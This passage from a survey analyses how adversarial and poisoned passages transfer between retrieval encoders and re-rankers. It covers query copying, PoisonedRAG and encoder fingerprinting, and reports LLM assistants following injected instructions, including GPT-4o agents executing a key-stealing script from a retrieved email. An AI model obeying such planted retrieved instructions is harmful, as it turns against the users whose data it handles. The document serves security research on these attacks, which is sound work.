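Li, Lupart and colleagues used SimLM, an open encoder, as the source model. For up to 100 queries from each of six datasets, they made an adversarial version of the document that SimLM ranked first and added it to the corpus. They did the same with HotFlip, and with a crude control that replaced 30 per cent of the document's tokens with random ones. They then tested all these texts unchanged on DPR, ColBERTv2, a re-ranker from the SimLM family and RankLLaMA, a ranker built on a large language model. Of these, only DPR compares one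 vector per text. A re-ranker reads the query and the passage together and outputs a score, so this is partly a test of transfer beyond embedding models.

The embedding-space method transferred better than HotFlip on most datasets, but the randomly damaged copies transferred best. The table shows this ranking alongside three measurements on NQ. BLEU ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a text shares more words and short phrases with the original. Perplexity is low when a text reads like ordinary language.

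| Method | Top 10 on SimLM | BLEU | Perplexity | Transfer to the other rankers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% random tokens | 21.7% | 0.348 | 2,890 | best |
| Embedding-space method | 49.0% | 0.099 | 231 | ahead of HotFlip on most datasets |
| HotFlip | 77.3% | 0.025 | 8,022 | behind the embedding-space method on most datasets |

Li, Lupart and colleagues speculate that their passages transfer better than HotFlip's because they have lower perplexity and so resemble normal text. Their control counts against this, because the damaged copies transfer better than the embedding-space passages despite having 9 to 22 times their perplexity, depending on the dataset. Overlap with the original document fits the results more closely, since the methods that share more words with it transfer better, although on SimLM itself the order of the methods is exactly reversed.

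Li, Lupart and colleagues reject random replacement as an attack because the result is too close to the original. GPT-4o-mini judged that 40 per cent of the randomly altered copies on NQ still expressed the same information, compared with 21 per cent of the embedding-space passages and 17 per cent of HotFlip's. But random replacement, as a control, also casts doubt on the other transfer results. The embedding-space passages retain some words from a document that SimLM ranked first for the query, and these words may explain their whole advantage over HotFlip. The researchers varied the constant λ from 1 to 9 in direct attacks on three encoders, and overlap fell steadily as λ rose. Repeating the transfer test at each value would test this explanation by showing whether transfer falls with overlap. Quora is the only one of the six datasets where HotFlip's passages share more with the original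 than the embedding-space passages do (0.074 against 0.051), so if overlap drives transfer, HotFlip should do at least as well there.

Their success rate is also much looser than ASR@k, because it counts a query as soon as the adversarial text outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document. Queries in TREC DL 2019, one of the datasets, have an average of 95 relevant documents each, so that document can be far down the list. Passages made by adding random noise to the vectors succeeded on 73.5 per cent of those queries on SimLM, but reached the top 10 for only 2.3 per cent. The order of the methods is therefore more informative than their transfer rates.

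The same goes for comparisons between targets. Li, Lupart and colleagues found DPR almost always harder to reach than the re-ranker or ColBERTv2, which they interpreted as robustness, but *SilentRetrieval* found DPR easier to reach than ColBERTv2. Li, Lupart and colleagues did not measure a ceiling by attacking the four targets directly, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the targets and how much from the passages.

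### Passages built from important words

In *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied code search, deliberately built passages out of important words. They had observed that shuffling the words of a sentence hardly changes its vector, and that some words affect it far more than others. For example, deleting "animal" from "Which animal is the fastest?" lowers the similarity to the original much more than deleting "is". The first observation does not hold for every text, since Chang and colleagues found that scattering optimized tokens through a message ruined the attack on Contriever and on OpenAI's model.

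Their method, DIGA, is a genetic algorithm that needs only the encoder's vectors. It starts with 100 random candidate passages, favouring tokens with a high TF-IDF weight (common in one text but rare in the collection). Over 200 generations, it recombines the candidates, replaces mostly unimportant tokens and keeps the passages closest to the mean vector of a group of queries. These are many-query passages, the kind that hardly transferred in the HotFlip studies.

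Wang and colleagues used the encoder GTR-base to make 50 passages for NFCorpus, the small medical collection, and tested them on ANCE, DPR-nq and BM25. They compared DIGA with HotFlip and with Vec2Text, a model trained to turn vectors back into text, which they used to generate a passage from each mean query vector. The table gives the ASR@20.

| Method | GTR-base (source) | ANCE | DPR-nq | BM25 |
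|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vec2Text | 38.7% | 9.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| DIGA | 44.3% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

HotFlip was by far the strongest attack on the source model and the only one that did not transfer at all. To save time, Wang and colleagues had cut it to 500 steps with 50 candidates each, a twentieth of the usual number of comparisons. If HotFlip began to fit the source model's peculiarities only late in a long search, the passages from this short run should have transferred a little, but they did not.

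The other two methods kept roughly a sixth to a quarter of their success on ANCE and almost none on DPR-nq. The DPR-nq result is hard to interpret without a direct attack on that encoder for the same corpus, because even HotFlip with full access to DPR-nq reached only 7 to 12 per cent of NQ queries.

Wang and colleagues call DIGA's transfer to BM25 "excellent" and attribute it to token matching, because the passages usually contain important words from the queries. This is plausible, since BM25 scores only matching words, and it would explain why HotFlip's passages failed here and why Zhong and colleagues' Contriever passages failed on BM25. But the effect is small. NFCorpus has 323 test queries, so 2.9 per cent is about nine queries, compared with about five for Vec2Text, and that difference could be chance.

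On ANCE, Vec2Text leads DIGA by only about six queries, even though Vec2Text writes the most natural text of the three methods and DIGA's passages are strings of tokens with much higher perplexity. As with the damaged copies, fluency makes little difference. The two methods' passages probably share vocabulary, which DIGA selects directly and Vec2Text recovers from the query vectors.

Passages that rely on subject words transfer poorly between datasets. With GTR-base as the retriever, DIGA passages made for one dataset reached between 5 and 30 per cent of its queries but never more than 1.8 per cent of the queries in another. HotFlip passages made for Contriever reached most queries in corpora on unrelated subjects but almost none on another encoder. Contriever is unusually easy to attack, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the contrast is plausible. Medical words help a passage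 match medical questions on many encoders, whereas exploiting a peculiarity of one encoder's weights can help it match any question on that encoder.

### Sentences written by a language model

*Led to Mislead* is the largest test of readable text. Its method, CRAFT, trains a language model to write one sentence that raises an existing document's ranking for one query. To build the training data, the researchers gave a language model the query and the five top-ranked documents and asked for candidate sentences. They inserted each sentence into the target document, checked the document's new position with a small re-ranker called MiniLM (not the encoder with the same name), and asked for improvements when the document did not rise far enough. They then trained two other language models on the successes, first by imitation and then on pairs of better and worse sentences.

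Each sentence had to include at least five terms associated with the query, or close equivalents, but could not answer the query or contain it. The terms came from the query and the top-ranked documents.

The test covered 200 new MS MARCO queries. For each query, the researchers re-ranked BM25's top 1,000 documents with MiniLM and chose ten targets, five from positions 51 to 100 and five from positions 996 to 1,000. The sentence added to each target had about 20 tokens. They then gave the altered documents, without further changes, to four rankers that were not used in training. The table shows how often the better version of CRAFT got a document into the top 10 or top 50.

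| Ranker | Mid-ranked: top 10 | Mid-ranked: top 50 | Bottom-ranked: top 10 | Bottom-ranked: top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (the source) | 44.5% | 95.8% | 22.2% | 70.5% |
| DistilRoBERTa (re-ranker) | 43.1% | 89.6% | 23.5% | 59.9% |
| ELECTRA (re-ranker) | 43.1% | 92.1% | 17.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6B | 27.6% | 84.6% | 4.6% | 31.4% |
| RankZephyr (large language model) | 19.0% | 62.2% | 5.6% | 25.5% |

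For mid-ranked documents, the sentences worked almost as well on the other two re-rankers. The drop was larger for bottom-ranked documents, whose top-50 rate fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. On Qwen3-Embedding, the only embedding model tested, the top-10 success rate was about three-fifths of the original for mid-ranked documents and a fifth for bottom-ranked ones. These figures are for re-ranking 1,000 candidates that already share words with the query, which is easier than ranking highly in a corpus of 8.8 million passages.

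The table has no column for unaltered documents, and some of the mid-ranked ones may already rank in the top 50 under a different ranker. The weakest rival attacks in the study give a rough estimate of how many. After PRADA, which swaps words for synonyms, or PAT, which adds a short trigger phrase, 21 to 25 per cent of the mid-ranked documents were in Qwen3-Embedding's top 50, but only 1 to 2 per cent were in its top 10. The CRAFT attack therefore accounts for nearly all of its top-10 rates, but not all of its top-50 rates.

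Brittle-BERT, a rival method, puts a string of trigger tokens at the start of a document, and its results got the lowest score of any method from a classifier of linguistic quality. It moved 12.9 per cent of mid-ranked documents into the top 10 on MiniLM and slightly more on DistilRoBERTa (16.1 per cent) and ELECTRA (18.1 per cent), but only 6.2 per cent on Qwen3-Embedding and 0.6 per cent on RankZephyr. Unnatural text can thus transfer between re-rankers of similar design, but the fluent sentences transferred much further.

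*Led to Mislead* attributes CRAFT's transfer to meaning rather than shared words, but the five-term rule makes the two hard to separate. For the query "learn how to fill out income tax return", the model added a sentence about "filling out income tax returns" to a document on employee business expenses, and the document rose from position 72 to 4. The added sentence obeys the rule against containing the query only by changing the endings of two words.

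The failures also suggest that the sentences work by adding relevance a document lacks. The researchers sampled 100 failures from each group and had a language model sort them by cause. Among mid-ranked documents, the most common cause was that the sentence repeated what the document already covered (40 cases). Among bottom-ranked documents, it was that the sentence drifted to a related but different topic (67 cases).

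The study did not test a sentence containing the same five terms and written by a language model without the special training, a control that would settle the matter. Huang and colleagues did compare trained and untrained models for *VerTox*.

### Copying the query

The simplest way to get a passage retrieved is to include the question itself in the passage. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues on assistants that look up sources, does this. It combines the target question, which gets the passage retrieved, with a false text that misleads the language model reading it. The attacker needs no gradients, surrogate model or requests to the target system. *Led to Mislead* calls this technique Query+ and describes it as common in attacks on such assistants.

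Copying the query into a passage requires no source model, so its success on any encoder shows what an attacker gets without optimization. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that copying the query was enough to reach the top 10 for 31 to 96 per cent of queries, depending on the encoder. The query's words helped on all nine encoders they tested, but by very different amounts.

The highest of these rates, on Contriever, is well above the 34 per cent average in Chang and colleagues' matrix for prefixes made on other encoders and tested on Contriever. The two experiments used different corpora, cutoffs and versions of Contriever, so the figures are not directly comparable.

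Copying is limited because the attacker must know the question, or at least guess its main words, and a short passage has room for only a few questions. Users may also phrase the question differently. It is unclear how much this weakens copied questions, although the code snippets of Wang, Huang and colleagues, whose new names came largely from the query, kept most of their gain on paraphrases. *Led to Mislead* argues that filters can also catch a verbatim question as unnatural repetition, but its detection tests covered trigger attacks and inserted sentences, not copied queries.

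### Ordinary relevance or a shared weakness

A sceptic can object that none of this is transfer in the sense that matters. A retriever that ranks a passage highly because it contains the question's words is doing what its developers trained it to do. If four other retrievers also rank it highly, that shows that they all work, not that they share a flaw. On this view, the success of the damaged copies is no more surprising than a search engine finding a page full of typing errors. Li, Lupart and colleagues build this objection into their definition of a successful attack, which requires a human reader to find the passage irrelevant to the original document.

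In the studies that measured it, most of the transfer needed no optimization against an encoder. On Cohere's model, prompting without an encoder accounted for about three-quarters of the *VerTox* generators' success. In code search, the gradient-free version of the attack, which mostly inserts query words, achieved 90 per cent of the full method's gain on Nomic-embed-code.

A relevant passage can still be harmful, because encoders learn to score whether a passage is about the query, not whether it is true. A passage with the wrong dose of a medicine and one with the right dose contain almost the same words, so any encoder is likely to score them alike. The false one misleads the person or language model that reads it, whatever the reason for its rank. In one example of this harm, Wang and colleagues made DIGA passages for 100 NQ queries and added an instruction to ignore the prompt and output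 "I don't know". GPT-3.5 did so for 51 per cent of the queries when it received five retrieved passages and for 67 per cent when it received ten.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Only success beyond that of plain text on the same subject is evidence that encoders share hidden weak points. But all of the success counts if the question is whether an attacker can harm the users of an unknown system.

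The sceptic also assumes that retrievers rank passages by relevance in the ordinary sense, but the copied queries suggest otherwise. A message that does not answer a question outranks passages that do, just because it contains a copy of the question. All nine encoders in that test take this shortcut of heavily rewarding the query's words to some extent, so they share a weakness by human standards of relevance.

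The damaged copies provide similar evidence. Three information retrieval specialists read a sample of 30 for Li, Lupart and colleagues and judged that 90 per cent did not answer the query, yet the damaged copies transferred best. But the specialists did not rate the undamaged originals, some of which may not have answered the query either. Rating the originals would show whether the rankers scored the copies highly because of relevance that survived the damage or only because of words that usually accompany relevance.

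## Attacks that optimize against substitute models

Direct transfer works only if the target happens to resemble the source model. Substitute attacks are designed to make transfer more likely. The attacker may train a model to copy the target's search results, optimize against a public model with an objective changed to make the passage depend less on that model, or optimize against several models together. The first method requires a target that answers the attacker's searches, so its success does not show that passages transfer to a system the attacker has never used.

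### Imitating the target's rankings

Search engine users see a ranked list of documents but not the scores. In an imitation attack, the attacker sends many queries, labels the top results as relevant and the lower ones as irrelevant, and trains a new model on these labels. The attacker has this model's weights and can therefore use gradient methods on it.

Early imitation attacks targeted re-rankers. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sent the MS MARCO test queries to a BERT-based re-ranker and trained a second BERT model on the resulting order. They used the second model to find synonyms that would raise a document's rank. The attack raised 96.7 per cent of web documents and 91.4 per cent of shorter passages, but this measure is generous because it counts a rise of even one position. Replacing part of the text with query words, which needs no model, raised 93.1 per cent of the documents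 and 99.5 per cent of the passages.

The attack also needed the target while it ran. After each replacement it checked the document's new rank and undid any change that had not helped. Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, which shows how much the substitute contributed:

| Version of the attack | Documents raised | Passages raised |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Replacements chosen at random, not by the substitute's gradients | 94.7% | 90.2% |
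| Words to replace chosen at random | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| No rank checks and no restriction to synonyms | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| The same, with replacements chosen at random | 5.8% | 10.6% |

The attack uses the substitute's gradients both to pick the words to replace and to choose their replacements. With rank checks, picking the words at random lowered success by 10.6 percentage points on documents and 4.3 on passages, while choosing the replacements at random lowered it by two points or less. Without the checks, choosing the replacements by gradient raised success from 5.8 to 39.6 per cent on documents and from 10.6 to 47.8 per cent on passages. All these gains depend on transfer from the substitute to the target, and they are much smaller when the attacker can check ranks.

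Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, measured how closely a substitute can match its target. They sent 6,980 MS MARCO queries to a target re-ranker and built about 2.7 million training examples, each pairing a passage with one that the target ranked lower. Their preferred substitute, which they had first trained on NQ, shared 77.0 per cent of its top ten results with the target. This was about as much as the 75.3 per cent shared by two re-rankers that they trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. A substitute without the earlier NQ training shared 72.3 per cent with the target. Raising the number of examples per query from about 400 to 1,000 did not consistently help.

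Short phrases optimized on the substitute then raised the rank of nearly 98 per cent of the passages that the target had ranked between 995 and 1,000, and moved nearly 40 per cent of them into the top 100.

These methods do not carry over well to dense retrievers. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a dense retriever the documents that PRADA had altered to fool a re-ranker. The retriever ranked 55.7 per cent of them lower than before, and 38.6 per cent fell out of the 100 candidates that it passes to the re-ranker.

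In their own attack, Liu, Zhang and colleagues imitated coCondenser, a BERT-based dense retriever. A re-ranker reordered coCondenser's results, and the attacker saw only the final order. They trained a plain BERT encoder on the results for MS MARCO's evaluation queries, but didn't report how many queries they used. With this substitute, they replaced up to 50 words in a document, or 20 in a passage, with synonyms. They chose replacements to move the document's vector towards several clusters of the results that the system returned for the query, and away from the document's original neighbours.

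The test used 500 queries and, for each query, documents from outside its candidate list. An attack succeeded if it moved the document into the list, which held 100 documents or 1,000 passages.

| Method | Documents entering the top 100 | Passages entering the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack with the target's own weights (ceiling) | 71.1% | 61.6% |
| Attack on the imitation | 69.9% | 60.5% |
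| Query words written over part of the text (control) | 61.1% | 52.0% |
| PRADA | 50.9% | 46.4% |
| PAT, the phrase attack from *Order-Disorder* | 43.1% | 38.6% |

The imitation attack reached 98 per cent of its ceiling, or 88 per cent after subtracting the control. By contrast, many-query passages that were transferred directly between open encoders achieved almost nothing.

The comparison favours imitation in some respects, though. Each document targeted one known query, and a place among 1,000 passages is much easier to reach than a place among 20. The restriction to synonyms also limits an attack with full access, because it leaves little room to exploit one model's weights. Of the documents that entered the list, the re-ranker placed only 2.1 per cent in the top tenth.

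The study measures attack success at two levels of fidelity, using the target itself and a substitute that retrieves slightly worse, with a mean reciprocal rank of 38.6 on documents against the target's 41.7. Retrievers with similar scores may still return different documents, and unlike *Order-Disorder*, the study does not report how much their results overlap.

Attacks may do much worse when the substitute imitates the target less closely. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) argue in *EMPRA* that these attacks need a great deal of data collected from the target, and that their success drops sharply when the substitute is trained on easily available data on other subjects. They give this as a reason to prefer their own attack, which uses no substitute ranker. *Order-Disorder* does not contradict this claim, because its substitute was trained first on NQ and then on the target's answers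 to thousands of MS MARCO queries.

### One public model and ten added tokens

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants to hide a page from search and can add ten tokens to the end of it. The attacker never queries the target and does not know the retriever, the corpus or the user's question. The substitute is Qwen1.5-4B, a general-purpose language model used without modification.

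A language model first writes questions that the document might answer. The attack then looks for the added tokens that

minimize: the highest similarity between the altered document and any of the questions

At the same time, it rewrites the questions to bring them closer to the document again. The tokens must then keep the document from being retrieved even for the closest question, so they should depend less on the wording of any one question.

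The theoretical argument starts from the observation that retrievers place texts on the same topic close together. A retriever is "precise" on a topic, with a gap of ε, if the similarity between any two texts on the topic exceeds the similarity between a text on the topic and an outside text by at least ε. The definition allows exceptions, and p is the share of outside texts for which the condition holds. Li, Cao and colleagues checked the condition with 240 generated texts on 24 topics. On a retriever based on Qwen1.5-7B, 99.6 per cent of outside texts met it for Baroque architecture at ε = 0, and 87.4 per cent at ε = 0.3. For comedy films, the shares were 87.0 and 0 per cent.

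The theorem concerns an altered document that is off-topic, meaning the substitute scores it as clearly less similar to every text on the topic than the topic's two least similar texts are to each other. If the target is precise on that topic, then with probability p the document's similarity to the query is at least ε lower than the similarity between any two texts on the topic. The formula in the main text states this limit using the substitute's similarities instead of the target's, which looks like a misprint.

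The argument assumes much of what it sets out to show. The substitute's scores determine that the document is off-topic, and the theorem then assumes that it is off-topic for the target too. A transfer test has to find out whether a second model also scores an optimized text as off-topic. The probability p also describes ordinary outside texts, such as an article on golf when the topic is cell biology, which differ from an article on cell biology with ten odd tokens at the end.

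When an attacked document's similarity fell under the substitute model, it also fell under the target model in 59 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. It fell by 0.05 or more under the target in only 1 to 8 per cent. Ten random tokens might lower the similarity nearly as often, so these results would need a comparison with such tokens to count as evidence of transfer.

The main test covered seven retrievers and four subjects (economics, psychology, biology and robotics) from BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult queries. Li, Cao and colleagues altered every relevant document and measured recall at 50, the share of relevant documents ranked in the top 50. The table shows averages across the four subjects.

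| Target | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (7B) | 44.2% | 37.5% | 15% |
| E5-Mistral (7B) | 39.6% | 35.4% | 11% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 6% |
| SFR-Mistral (7B) | 42.8% | 40.5% | 5% |
| EmbeddingGemma (300M) | 41.9% | 39.9% | 5% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (0.6B) | 33.3% | 32.9% | 1% |

The largest fall is on the larger model from the substitute's family. The paper also predicts that better retrievers are easier to attack. The order of the results fits this fairly well, except for E5-Mistral, but better retrievers also have more relevant documents to lose. Li, Cao and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-Embedding's developers trained it to withstand added text, but they have no direct evidence.

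Almost all of the drop in recall on the sibling model, Qwen1.5, came from comparing token vectors, which the substitute model looks up for each token before any processing. When the researchers instead compared the substitute's final vectors, which correspond to an embedding, average recall fell only from 44.2 to 43.4 per cent. On EmbeddingGemma, the choice of vectors made little difference (40.2 against 39.9 per cent).

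PRADA, one of the rival attacks, used the Qwen substitute, the true query and access to the target. It lowered average recall by at most 1.7 points on the targets with clear figures. This is a weak test of imitation, because PRADA could train on only 10 per cent of the queries, about 40 across all four subjects, whereas *Order-Disorder* used nearly 7,000.

To hide a document, the added tokens only have to lower its score until other documents pass it. A document at rank 45 has to fall just six places to leave the top 50. To promote a passage, the attacker has to bring its vector near a particular query and beat the best legitimate texts there. Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6 billion parameters was the easiest target for promotion in the matrix of Chang and colleagues, but the hardest to hide documents from. An encoder that gives a high score to any text with a few words on the subject would produce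 both results, though nobody has tested this explanation.

Li, Cao and colleagues also reversed their objective to promote one randomly chosen economics document for every economics query. The document's recall at 50 rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, too small an increase to show that the method can promote documents.

### Fluent passages optimized on Contriever

*SilentRetrieval* also uses a public model as its substitute, but aims to promote a passage for one known query. It takes the passage that already ranks first for the query, uses Contriever to adjust it while limiting unnatural wording, and appends a sentence with a false claim. It then inserts the finished documents, unchanged, into an NQ corpus of 361,000 passages indexed by other models. This is direct transfer, because Contriever was not fitted to the target models.

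The documents reached the top ten for 84.6 per cent of queries on Contriever. Success rates were 67.3 per cent on the open encoder BGE-base and, for two commercial models, 64.7 per cent on OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002 and 57.2 per cent on Cohere's embed-v3. The targets also included DPR and ColBERTv2.

It is unclear how much of this comes from optimization. The starting passage already answers the query, so any good retriever would tend to rank it highly. On Contriever, appending the false claim to the original passage without optimization still gave 38.2 per cent. The paper reports no such control for the other retrievers, and no upper bound from attacking them directly.

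The figure for Contriever is exactly 84.6 per cent for the optimized passage alone, with a fixed template sentence, and with a generated one. The paper explains that all three share the same optimized text, but it also says that rank depends on the vector of the whole passage, so the added sentence could change the rank. If the 84.6 per cent was measured before the false claim was added, the transfer rates may have been too.

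### Several source models at once

When a passage must score well on several encoders, the optimizer is less likely to keep changes that exploit only one of them. The toy example with two encoders illustrates this, and *Confundo* reports a similar effect, though for whole question-answering systems and not for retrieval alone.

In *SilentRetrieval*, adding a re-ranker after Contriever reduced the share of queries with the false document in the top ten from 84.6 to 73.2 per cent. Including a re-ranker's score in the attack's objective raised the share to 79.4 per cent, but increased the time per document from 15 to 42 minutes. When the system also used keyword search, an attack adapted to all three components recovered less, raising the share from 67.3 to 71.6 per cent. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of optimizing for several models while keeping the text fluent. Because the objective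 used the same kind of re-ranker as the tested system, the experiment shows that one text can work against several known models, but not that it would also work against an unknown one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a single attack for different retrievers and re-rankers as future work. A clean test on embedding retrievers would optimize each passage on several encoders, measure it on an encoder left out of the optimization, and compare it with passages optimized on the best single encoder using the same amount of computation. The test would need to include passages that target many queries, since passages that target one query sometimes transfer even when optimized on only one encoder. An experimenter also cannot simply add the encoders' gradients, because encoders score on different scales and some have different vocabularies.

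### When the substitute is weak

A substitute attack may fail because the target is robust or because the substitute differs too much from it. In their 2026 study of large retrievers, Li and colleagues warn that a weak substitute "can substantially underestimate attackability", so they preferred to insert each encoder's passages unchanged into the other encoders' corpora.

That choice makes their test simpler to interpret, but it doesn't remove the problem, because each source model is in effect a substitute that nobody matched to the target. Their success rates below 1 per cent show that HotFlip passages from one such encoder almost always fail on the others, but leave open whether the same targets would withstand an attacker who had trained a close imitation. The results on coCondenser suggest that a good imitation can be nearly as effective as full access to the target.

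A substitute can also be weak in the sense that it is a poor search engine, which seems to matter less. Huang and colleagues trained their generators for *VerTox* with SimLM-base, which had the lowest average retrieval quality of all the models in their study. They therefore call the transfer to stronger models especially significant. On Cohere's model, however, most of the success came from fluent text about the query's subject, which does not require a good substitute.

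When an attack does rely on the substitute, its success rate is hard to interpret without a measure of how closely the substitute matches the target, such as the overlap in top-ten results that *Order-Disorder* reports. If the attack fails even though the two models agree on most results, the target may well be hard to attack, but if they agree on few, we learn almost nothing about the target from the failure.

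## What weak transfer means for attackers and defenders

Zhong and colleagues took their transfer results as a sign that black-box attacks on retrievers would be difficult. Later transfer matrices support this for the attack they had in mind, in which many-query HotFlip passages are planted in a system with a different encoder. The claim is too strong for black-box attacks in general, because an attacker without a model's weights may still be able to optimize passages against that model. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 transfer rates were all below 1 per cent, caution that such low rates do not make every black-box risk negligible, and they describe attacks through a substitute model that closely matches the target as an open threat.

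### Four kinds of access

The protection that weak transfer gives depends on the attacker's access to the target's encoder:

| The target's encoder | Can the attacker optimize on it? | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Known open model | Yes, with the weights | The model's resistance to direct attack |
| Commercial service that sells embeddings | Yes, by sending it texts | The same, plus the price of the requests |
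| Privately tuned model | No | Transfer from a public model, or the quality of an imitation |
| Unknown model | Not until the attacker identifies it | Transfer, or a good guess |

If the system runs a known open model, the attacker can download the same weights and doesn't need transfer. Only the model's resistance to direct attack then matters. GASLITE always succeeded for a single known query, but its success on general queries varied widely between encoders.

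A commercial embedding service hides its model's weights but returns a vector for any text a customer sends. Chang and colleagues put the cost of optimizing adversarial passages against such a service at $0.21 per target query for OpenAI's and Voyage AI's models and at most $0.76 for Alibaba's. Weak transfer to OpenAI's model therefore does little to protect a system known to use that model.

Chang and colleagues call the vulnerability "universal rather than model-specific". That is fair in that direct attacks succeeded on all eight of their encoders, but too strong if it means that one text works on every encoder, since success in their transfer matrix ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They acknowledge that they did not test systems with keyword search or re-rankers.

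A company closes both routes if it tunes an encoder on its own data, keeps the weights private and doesn't sell the model's vectors. Weak transfer then protects its system. But an attacker who can send the system many searches can train an imitation of the encoder, and in the coCondenser experiment the imitation was almost as useful as the target's weights.

Keeping the encoder secret protects a system only until the attacker learns which encoder it uses. Even before then, the attacker can paste the expected question into the malicious text, which requires no knowledge of the encoder. In Chang and colleagues' tests on a real email archive, an email containing the original question reached the top five every time in three of four single-assistant tasks and 56 to 63 per cent of the time in the fourth, even though the assistant often reworded the question before searching. Their description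 of the technique as barely succeeding is too strong for these results.

### A simple risk formula

For each encoder that a system might use, let p be the probability that it uses that encoder, and s the attack's success rate on it. The overall risk is the sum of the products:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

For a single target, p is the probability the attacker assigns to each encoder. For a public web page that many systems index, p is the share of those systems that use each encoder, and the formula gives the attack's average success rate across them.

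Suppose a passage succeeds on 90 per cent of queries against encoder A. The table gives the risk in two hypothetical markets. In the first, 60 per cent of systems use A. In the second, ten encoders, including A, each have a 10 per cent share.

| Success rate on every other encoder | 60% of systems use A | Ten encoders with 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 9% |
| 5% | 56% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 66% | 36% |

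In the concentrated market, the risk is 54 per cent even if a passage never transfers. Transfer matters more in the dispersed market, where raising the transfer rate from 0 to 30 per cent quadruples the risk.

Dispersion gives less protection if the attacker can plant several passages. If the attacker writes one passage for each of the ten encoders, and each passage succeeds on 90 per cent of queries on its own encoder, the risk in the dispersed market is at least 90 per cent even without transfer. But the attacker has to do ten times the work and insert ten texts, which gives a defender more chances to notice one.

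There is little public evidence on how concentrated deployment is among a few embedding models, and no survey appears to have counted which encoders production systems use. Chang and colleagues say that deployed systems often depend on closed providers and name OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as an example, but they give no market shares. Default settings probably add to the concentration. OpenWebUI uses MiniLM unless the operator selects something else, so all installations that keep the default share one encoder. The case study of a security vendor's documents in *Semantic Chameleon* also used MiniLM.

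A popular encoder's exposure depends on the attack. MiniLM, for instance, resists attacks on general queries but not attacks on one known query. If it were widely used, attacks on general queries would still pose little risk, but attacks on predictable questions would pose a high risk.

The formula covers only retrieval, so an estimate of harm should also multiply each term by the chance that the system acts on what it retrieves. That chance depends on the system. In Chang and colleagues' email tests, a malicious email containing a script to steal login keys reached the top five for every question. A single GPT-4o assistant executed the script in 2 to 4 per cent of trials, while a team of cooperating GPT-4o agents, attacked with instructions adapted to that set-up, executed it in 72 to 80 per cent.

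### Keeping the encoder secret

An operator can keep a system's encoder secret without changing its search results. But Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, found that an attacker can often identify the encoder by querying the system, a technique called fingerprinting.

They tested 53 retrievers and gave the simulated attacker access to 19 of them. The attacker had to name the target's retriever or report that it was not among the 19. The number of queries was roughly the number of candidates. Success depended little on how much of the search result the system displayed:

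| What the system shows | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Full ranking of passages | 100% |
| Top three passages, in no particular order | 94.3% |
| Only a language model's answer | 92.5% |

When the passages are visible, the method sends ordinary queries and looks for the candidate encoder that returns the same passages. When only the answer is visible, it sends queries optimized to affect one encoder distinctively and the others little. Weak transfer hampers an attacker who doesn't know the encoder, but it also helps the attacker identify it.

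For 34 of the 53 retrievers, the correct answer was "not on the list". If the success rates include those cases, as the task definition implies, an attacker who always gave that answer would score 64 per cent. The reported rates are still far higher, and would correspond to 50 and 49 correct answers out of 53.

Fingerprinting raises the risk in the earlier example of a dispersed market. With a 5 per cent transfer rate, the risk figure is 13.5 per cent for an attacker who prepares one passage for encoder A. If fingerprinting identifies the right encoder nine times in ten, and the attacker optimizes on whichever encoder it identifies, the figure rises to about 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05).

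Garra and colleagues conclude that a system gains little security from hiding its encoder. That is reasonable for a public search engine or chatbot, but too strong for a system that outsiders can write to but not query. For instance, anyone can email a victim, but only the victim can question the assistant that searches the inbox. Hiding the encoder helps more in such a system, unless the assistant is a mass-market product, because the attacker can then open an account and fingerprint the same product.

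Keeping the encoder secret is still a poor sole defence, because there are few plausible encoders to choose from. Guessing one of 53 is about as hard as guessing a one-letter password, upper or lower case. A leaked encoder is also much slower to replace than a leaked password, because the operator has to recompute the vector of every passage in the corpus.

### Private fine-tuning

A privately tuned encoder is better protected than a public one whose name is secret, because the attacker has no copy to optimize on or compare with the target. Fingerprinting could at best show that the model is not on the list of candidates. Garra and colleagues' task doesn't include identifying the public model that a private one was tuned from, although an attacker might guess it.

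The closest test of an attack on a private fine-tuned model used passages made with Contriever against Contriever-ms, its fine-tuned version. The transfer rate for many-query passages was below 0.5 per cent. Contriever-ms is public, but it can stand in for a private model here because the passages were made with its parent. Fine-tuning also roughly doubled retrieval quality on MS MARCO, the data used for the tuning, so this defence did not reduce quality on the intended task. Lighter tuning might protect less, and a passage aimed at a single question may still work even after tuning like this, since GASLITE passages transferred to some extent between the two models.

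Direct attacks on Contriever-ms still work well, so weak transfer protects it only if its weights stay private and outsiders can't build a good imitation.

### Changing the encoder

Replacing the encoder may disable adversarial passages that attackers have already planted. No study appears to have tested this on a running retrieval system, but a transfer matrix approximates it, with the old encoder as the source and the new one as the target. Transfer rates between open encoders are near zero, which suggests that changing encoders would disable most passages designed to match many queries.

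Transfer is less predictable for passages that target a single query. Based on Chang and colleagues' transfer matrix, switching from OpenAI's model to a Qwen model would leave at least 80 per cent of the attacks working, while switching from Qwen to OpenAI would stop most of them. Liang and colleagues' cache attacks still produced collisions 23 to 65 per cent of the time on other encoders.

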